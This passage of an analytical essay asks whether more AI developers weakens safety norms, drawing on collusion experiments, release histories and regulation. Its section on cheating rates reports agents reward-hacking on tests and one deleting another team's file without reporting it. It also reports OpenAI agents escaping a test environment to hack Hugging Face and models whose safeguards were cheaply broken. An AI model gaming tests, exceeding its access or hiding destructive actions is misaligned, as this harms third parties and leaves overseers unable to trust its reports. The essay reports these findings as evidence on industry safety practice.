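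Every race in that experiment had two players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran a similar game with two to five players, but the players were AI models. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but couldn't keep track of the race or work out their expected payoffs. The results are therefore a poor guide to how company executives would react to a fifth competitor.

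### How crowded the front has become

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but it still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Most of the 38 additional developers are too far behind to put much pressure on the leaders' release dates.

The leaderboard data from Raman and colleagues come closer to measuring that pressure. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the twentieth-best model shrank by 61%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth-best shrank by 66%. Both shrank more than the gap between the leader and the tenth-best. The number of developers within 200 rating points of the leader grew by a factor of only 1.4, much less than the number within 100 points. Many of the companies that were already fairly close have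 therefore moved closer.

But the models of safety races depend on the gap between first and second place, and these figures start at tenth. One developer can also hold several of the top ten places. The lead changed quickly in 2025, and Grok 4.1 held first place on LM Arena for only one day, which is better evidence that the margin at the top can be tiny.

The time a company gains from a rating lead also depends on how fast ratings are rising. If the best rating rises by 100 points a year, a 25-point lead gives the company three months for testing. If progress doubles in speed, the same lead gives it six weeks. LM Arena measures which answers people prefer, but companies' models can differ much more in hacking ability, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed.

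### Evidence of hurried releases

The best-documented cases concern OpenAI. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that some of the staff involved thought the process had failed. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests but doesn't prove that Google in particular influenced the date.

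The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers of o3 less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both explanations could be true. Automation lets a company do the same tests in less time, but GPT-4's testers found some dangerous abilities only after a couple of months.

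In December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff from planned products to improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for releasing the model that week. This is good evidence that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests.

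Google was also criticized for publishing its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it made the model available in March 2025. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. A late report keeps outsiders from checking a company's safety testing in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the company skipped the testing.

AI companies could underinvest in safety even if they weren't rushing. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they underinvest in safety research partly because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Trout works for a company that insures against AI risks and would gain from the insurance mandate the article recommends, but the point about benefits going to others applies to most kinds of research.

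None of these cases isolates the effect of the number of competitors. OpenAI had few close rivals when it was testing GPT-4. By the time of o3, it had more rivals, they were closer, and the market was worth far more. OpenAI had also changed its testing methods and lost several senior safety staff. A single strong competitor, Google, could account for both the GPT-4o launch date and the code red. To separate the effect of an additional competitor from the effect of a closer one, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested its models before and after a newcomer caught up. Developers rarely publish their testing dates.

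## Do a few companies keep safety norms better than many?

The case for having few AI developers depends on the idea that small groups are better at keeping agreements. Economists have tested this idea for half a century, mostly with agreements on price or output, because those are easy to measure. A promise to test models before release is harder to check. But in an experiment, economists can change the number of firms while holding most other things steady, which nobody can do with AI companies.

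### Where "few" ends

In *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973), the economist Reinhard Selten tried to work out where a small group ends and a large one begins. As Selten later summarised the model, firms first decide whether to take part in cartel talks, then bargain over production quotas, and finally choose how much to supply.

The decision to take part matters most, because a firm that stays out can sell more while the others hold back. The Cournot market from the excess-entry example shows this in simplified form. If all n firms join a cartel, they share the monopoly profit and each earns A²/(4n). If one stays out, the others do best by committing to supply A/2 between them. The outsider then supplies A/4 and earns A²/16, however many firms are in the cartel. With three firms, each earns more inside the cartel, and with four, each earns the same either way. With five, the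 outsider earns 25% more than it would inside, and with six, 50% more. Selten's fuller model put the dividing line between few and many firms at five.

An AI company that stays out of a safety agreement has the same advantage.

People were worse at colluding than Selten's firms. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran experimental markets with two, three, four or five firms. Participants stayed in the same market for 25 rounds and chose how much to produce, without talking to each other. Some pairs held output down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded.

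Later experiments had mostly similar results. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people, and found that collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four. More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually learned to collude, but no market with four firms became permanently collusive.

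Adding a firm usually changes the payoffs as well as the number of firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) separated the two by making each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total. The reward for colluding and the temptation to cheat then stayed the same with two, three or four firms, and the number of firms no longer affected average output. Martinez Martinez and Normann also controlled for whether cooperation could last in theory, and argue that larger groups still make it riskier because each member has to trust more people. In AI, a new competitor nearly always changes the incentives too, so experiments that let payoffs change with the number of firms are the better guide. But Hanaki and Masiliūnas's result suggests that reducing the gain from cheating could preserve safety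 norms as well as keeping companies out would.

### What talking changes

In all those experiments, the firms had to cooperate without communicating. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let participants exchange typed messages for a minute before each round in one phase, though their promises weren't binding. Customers would pay up to 100, and the firm with the lowest price got all of them.

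| Firms | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Average length of an agreement at the top price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 rounds |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 rounds |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 rounds |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 rounds |

Smaller groups did better in both phases, but being able to talk mattered more than group size. Eight firms that could talk charged slightly more than two firms that couldn't.

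The 1 − 1/n condition from the theory of cartels predicted these results badly. After the twentieth round there was a five-in-six chance of another each time, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. Under the condition, four firms could then sustain a high price without talking, and eight couldn't sustain one even if they talked. But four firms charged 6 when they didn't talk, while eight firms charged 55 when they did. Talking seems to give firms a reason to expect the others to cooperate, which the condition leaves out.

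Once people had talked, they could cooperate without talking. When Fonseca and Normann let four firms talk in the first phase and then stopped them from talking, the average price in the silent phase was 67. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) repeated the comparison in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* with firms that chose output instead of price. They found that the number of firms made no significant difference when the firms could talk.

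Among real cartels, small groups have no clear advantage either. Fonseca and Normann cite a review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow that found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and the likelihood of collusion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because economists can study only the cartels that investigators caught, and two firms that can keep prices high without communicating don't need to form a cartel.

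### When a breach is hard to see

Fonseca and Normann's participants saw every price after every round, but AI companies can't see one another's safety tests. Experiments suggest that this difference matters. *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) found that people in a repeated cooperation game still cooperated but earned less as their information about each other's behaviour got worse. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) found that people kept cooperating with unreliable and even private information, partly by being more forgiving.

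Forgiveness protects cheats as well as honest companies. Suppose an audit wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time and correctly flags a cheat half the time. If rivals wait for two flags in a row before retaliating, they punish an honest company only 0.25% of the time, but they catch a cheat only 25% of the time. That tradeoff may be sensible for a price agreement, but it is much worse if a single missed breach could put a dangerous model on the market.

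Safety norms are also easier to keep if companies can punish only the one that breaks them. Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, found that such targeted punishment increased collusion in groups of every size from two to eight firms, and that beyond two firms the effect was stronger in larger groups. If a chip or cloud supplier cut off one developer, that would be a punishment of this kind.

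A safety agreement also has a weakest-link problem. One company can release a dangerous ability that all the others have withheld, whereas a cartel can survive one small firm selling cheaply. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a game like this in 1990, in which everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort anyone chose. Nearly all pairs that stayed together reached the highest effort, while groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest. In 2006 Roberto Weber found that some groups grew to 12 without this collapse if they started as pairs, added people slowly and showed each newcomer how the others had behaved, but the AI industry has not grown in anything like this orderly way.

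Two older industries have tried safety agreements among many companies. American chemical manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in 2000 and found no sign that members were cutting pollution faster than other companies; if anything, members were slower. At the time, the programme had no real penalty for members that ignored it.

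The American nuclear industry did much better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, more than 50 utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them confidentially. A federal regulator backed it, and in 1988 its criticism helped force out the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, whose operators had been sleeping on duty. But most utilities then were local monopolies, so they could share what they knew about safety without losing customers, which AI companies can't do.

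### Which AI companies keep the norms

The three leading AI companies were early to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google did so in May 2024. Meta published one in February 2025, the deadline that 16 companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul, and xAI published only a draft that month. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for their safety practices and Google a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or lower.

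Companies funded before they had a product vary just as much. Magic published a safety policy in July 2024, seven months before Meta did, when it had no product on general sale. Thinking Machines Lab discussed Inkling's safety in its announcement of the model and linked to a model card. SSI has given outsiders almost nothing to assess.

The two leaders with the best grades have also given outsiders the most access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

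The companies split differently on public commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, commits its signatories to less. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

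Google, one of only three leaders, did not sign the Paris text, a mild agreement with no legal force, but all three signed a stricter one that helps them show they comply with European law. Two documents are limited evidence, and Google's reasons may have been unrelated to safety. Still, legal backing looks more important here than the number of companies.

### xAI's record

xAI is the best example for people who think that newcomers weaken norms. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a report some six weeks after the release, about twice as long as Google had taken with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

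xAI finished its safety framework in August 2025, three months after its own deadline. The framework allowed the company to release a model as long as it lied in fewer than half of its answers on a test of honesty under pressure. That is a limit, but it's hard to imagine a model the company would want to sell that failed it.

The most serious public failure came in January 2026, when users of X had Grok edit photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and argued that Grok makes only what users ask for and refuses illegal requests. xAI then restricted the feature. Musk's defence blames users, but other companies' image tools had blocked most requests of this kind.

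### Cheating rates and safeguards

The results of tests that compare models directly don't divide neatly between incumbents and newcomers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on "reward hacking", which means finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

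| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for OpenAI Sol and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The figures for Anthropic, xAI and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly.

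The worst score belongs to Google, one of the world's oldest AI developers, though Grok's rate does fit the view that late entrants are careless. Google's own models differ by 55 percentage points, more than its best model differs from Grok. Google may have put less work into its weaker model, or weaker models may take shortcuts when they can't do the task. Either way, a company's age and wealth don't reliably predict how its models behave.

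OpenAI's score shouldn't reassure anyone too much either. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The institute examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

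Google's result was also close to xAI's in a test of safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research group, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Anthropic, which did well on both tests, was a newcomer five years ago.

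### Has entry weakened anyone's promises?

Bad behaviour by one company does more damage if others relax their own safeguards in response, and some leading companies reserved the right to do so. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the danger. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a risk that a rival was already creating.

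Clauses like these make the number of companies matter more. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, a company with two rivals has a 19% chance of being free to relax its own safeguards. With six rivals, the chance is 47%.

I know of no company that has formally used one of these clauses. The closest case was in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The new one separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was leading the race. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also promised more regular public reports on risk, so the change wasn't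 purely a retreat.

This is good evidence that competition weakened a safety promise, but poor evidence that the entry of new competitors did. OpenAI and Google were already Anthropic's rivals when it made the original promise in 2023, and two strong competitors may have been enough to weaken it.

### Talking without breaking the law

If communication between companies affects safety norms more than the number of companies does, then the law on what competitors may say to each other is important. American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products is close to what it was written to prevent. Good intentions are a weak defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 because it wouldn't accept an argument that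 competition itself was dangerous.

Amodei has asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies can discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work didn't have to wait for one. Both could be right, since companies can publish research and share warnings about attacks with little legal risk, while a promise to hold back a model carries more.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need other evidence. But a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect triple damages, and the companies' lawyers may well advise them to say nothing. The companies would then be closer to the silent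 markets, in which even four firms failed.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which conversations are legally safe, such as comparing test methods, without letting companies fix prices or release dates. Fonseca and Normann's experiment supports the experts' caution, because if four firms can keep prices high after they stop talking, regulators can't assume that companies will forget what they learned about one another in a safety meeting. The result also suggests that even a short period of lawful talks could do lasting good.

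Even with permission to talk, three companies could disagree about how dangerous a model is or which of them should give up the most. The leader may prefer a freeze, which the other two would see as a way of keeping them behind.

### Rules that bind every entrant

A public rule avoids much of this difficulty, because a company doesn't have to trust its rivals or get their consent. Suppose a company would gain g by skipping a safety test, has a probability q of being caught, and would then pay a fine f. It does better to run the test if

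q × f > g.

The condition doesn't directly depend on the number of companies, although the number can still matter indirectly if closer rivals make skipping the test more profitable. A regulator also has more inspecting to do when there are more companies. But a newcomer can't undo the rule by refusing to join, just as a new rocket company can't opt out of American launch licensing.

A fine has to be large enough for the company to notice. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic now takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. If regulators caught half of all violations, a $2 billion fine would deter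 a company from breaking a rule when it stood to gain less than about $1 billion.

Governments could base the standard on existing practice. FAR.AI proposes a minimum for safeguards made up entirely of defences some developers already use, so a company that fell short couldn't easily claim that the requirement was impossible. Trout suggests making developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. Each would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety, since an accident at one would cost them all. The insurer could inspect them and charge careless companies more, providing the penalty that Responsible Care lacked. Companies can also jointly ask for such rules with little legal risk, because American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition.

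Current rules can exempt the newcomers that worry people most. California's requirement to publish a framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SSI could spend billions on a model more powerful than any now on sale and stay exempt as long as it sold nothing. European rules for general-purpose models mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market, which SSI may not do until its work is finished. A threshold based on computing power alone, applied during training, would cover such a company before its first release.
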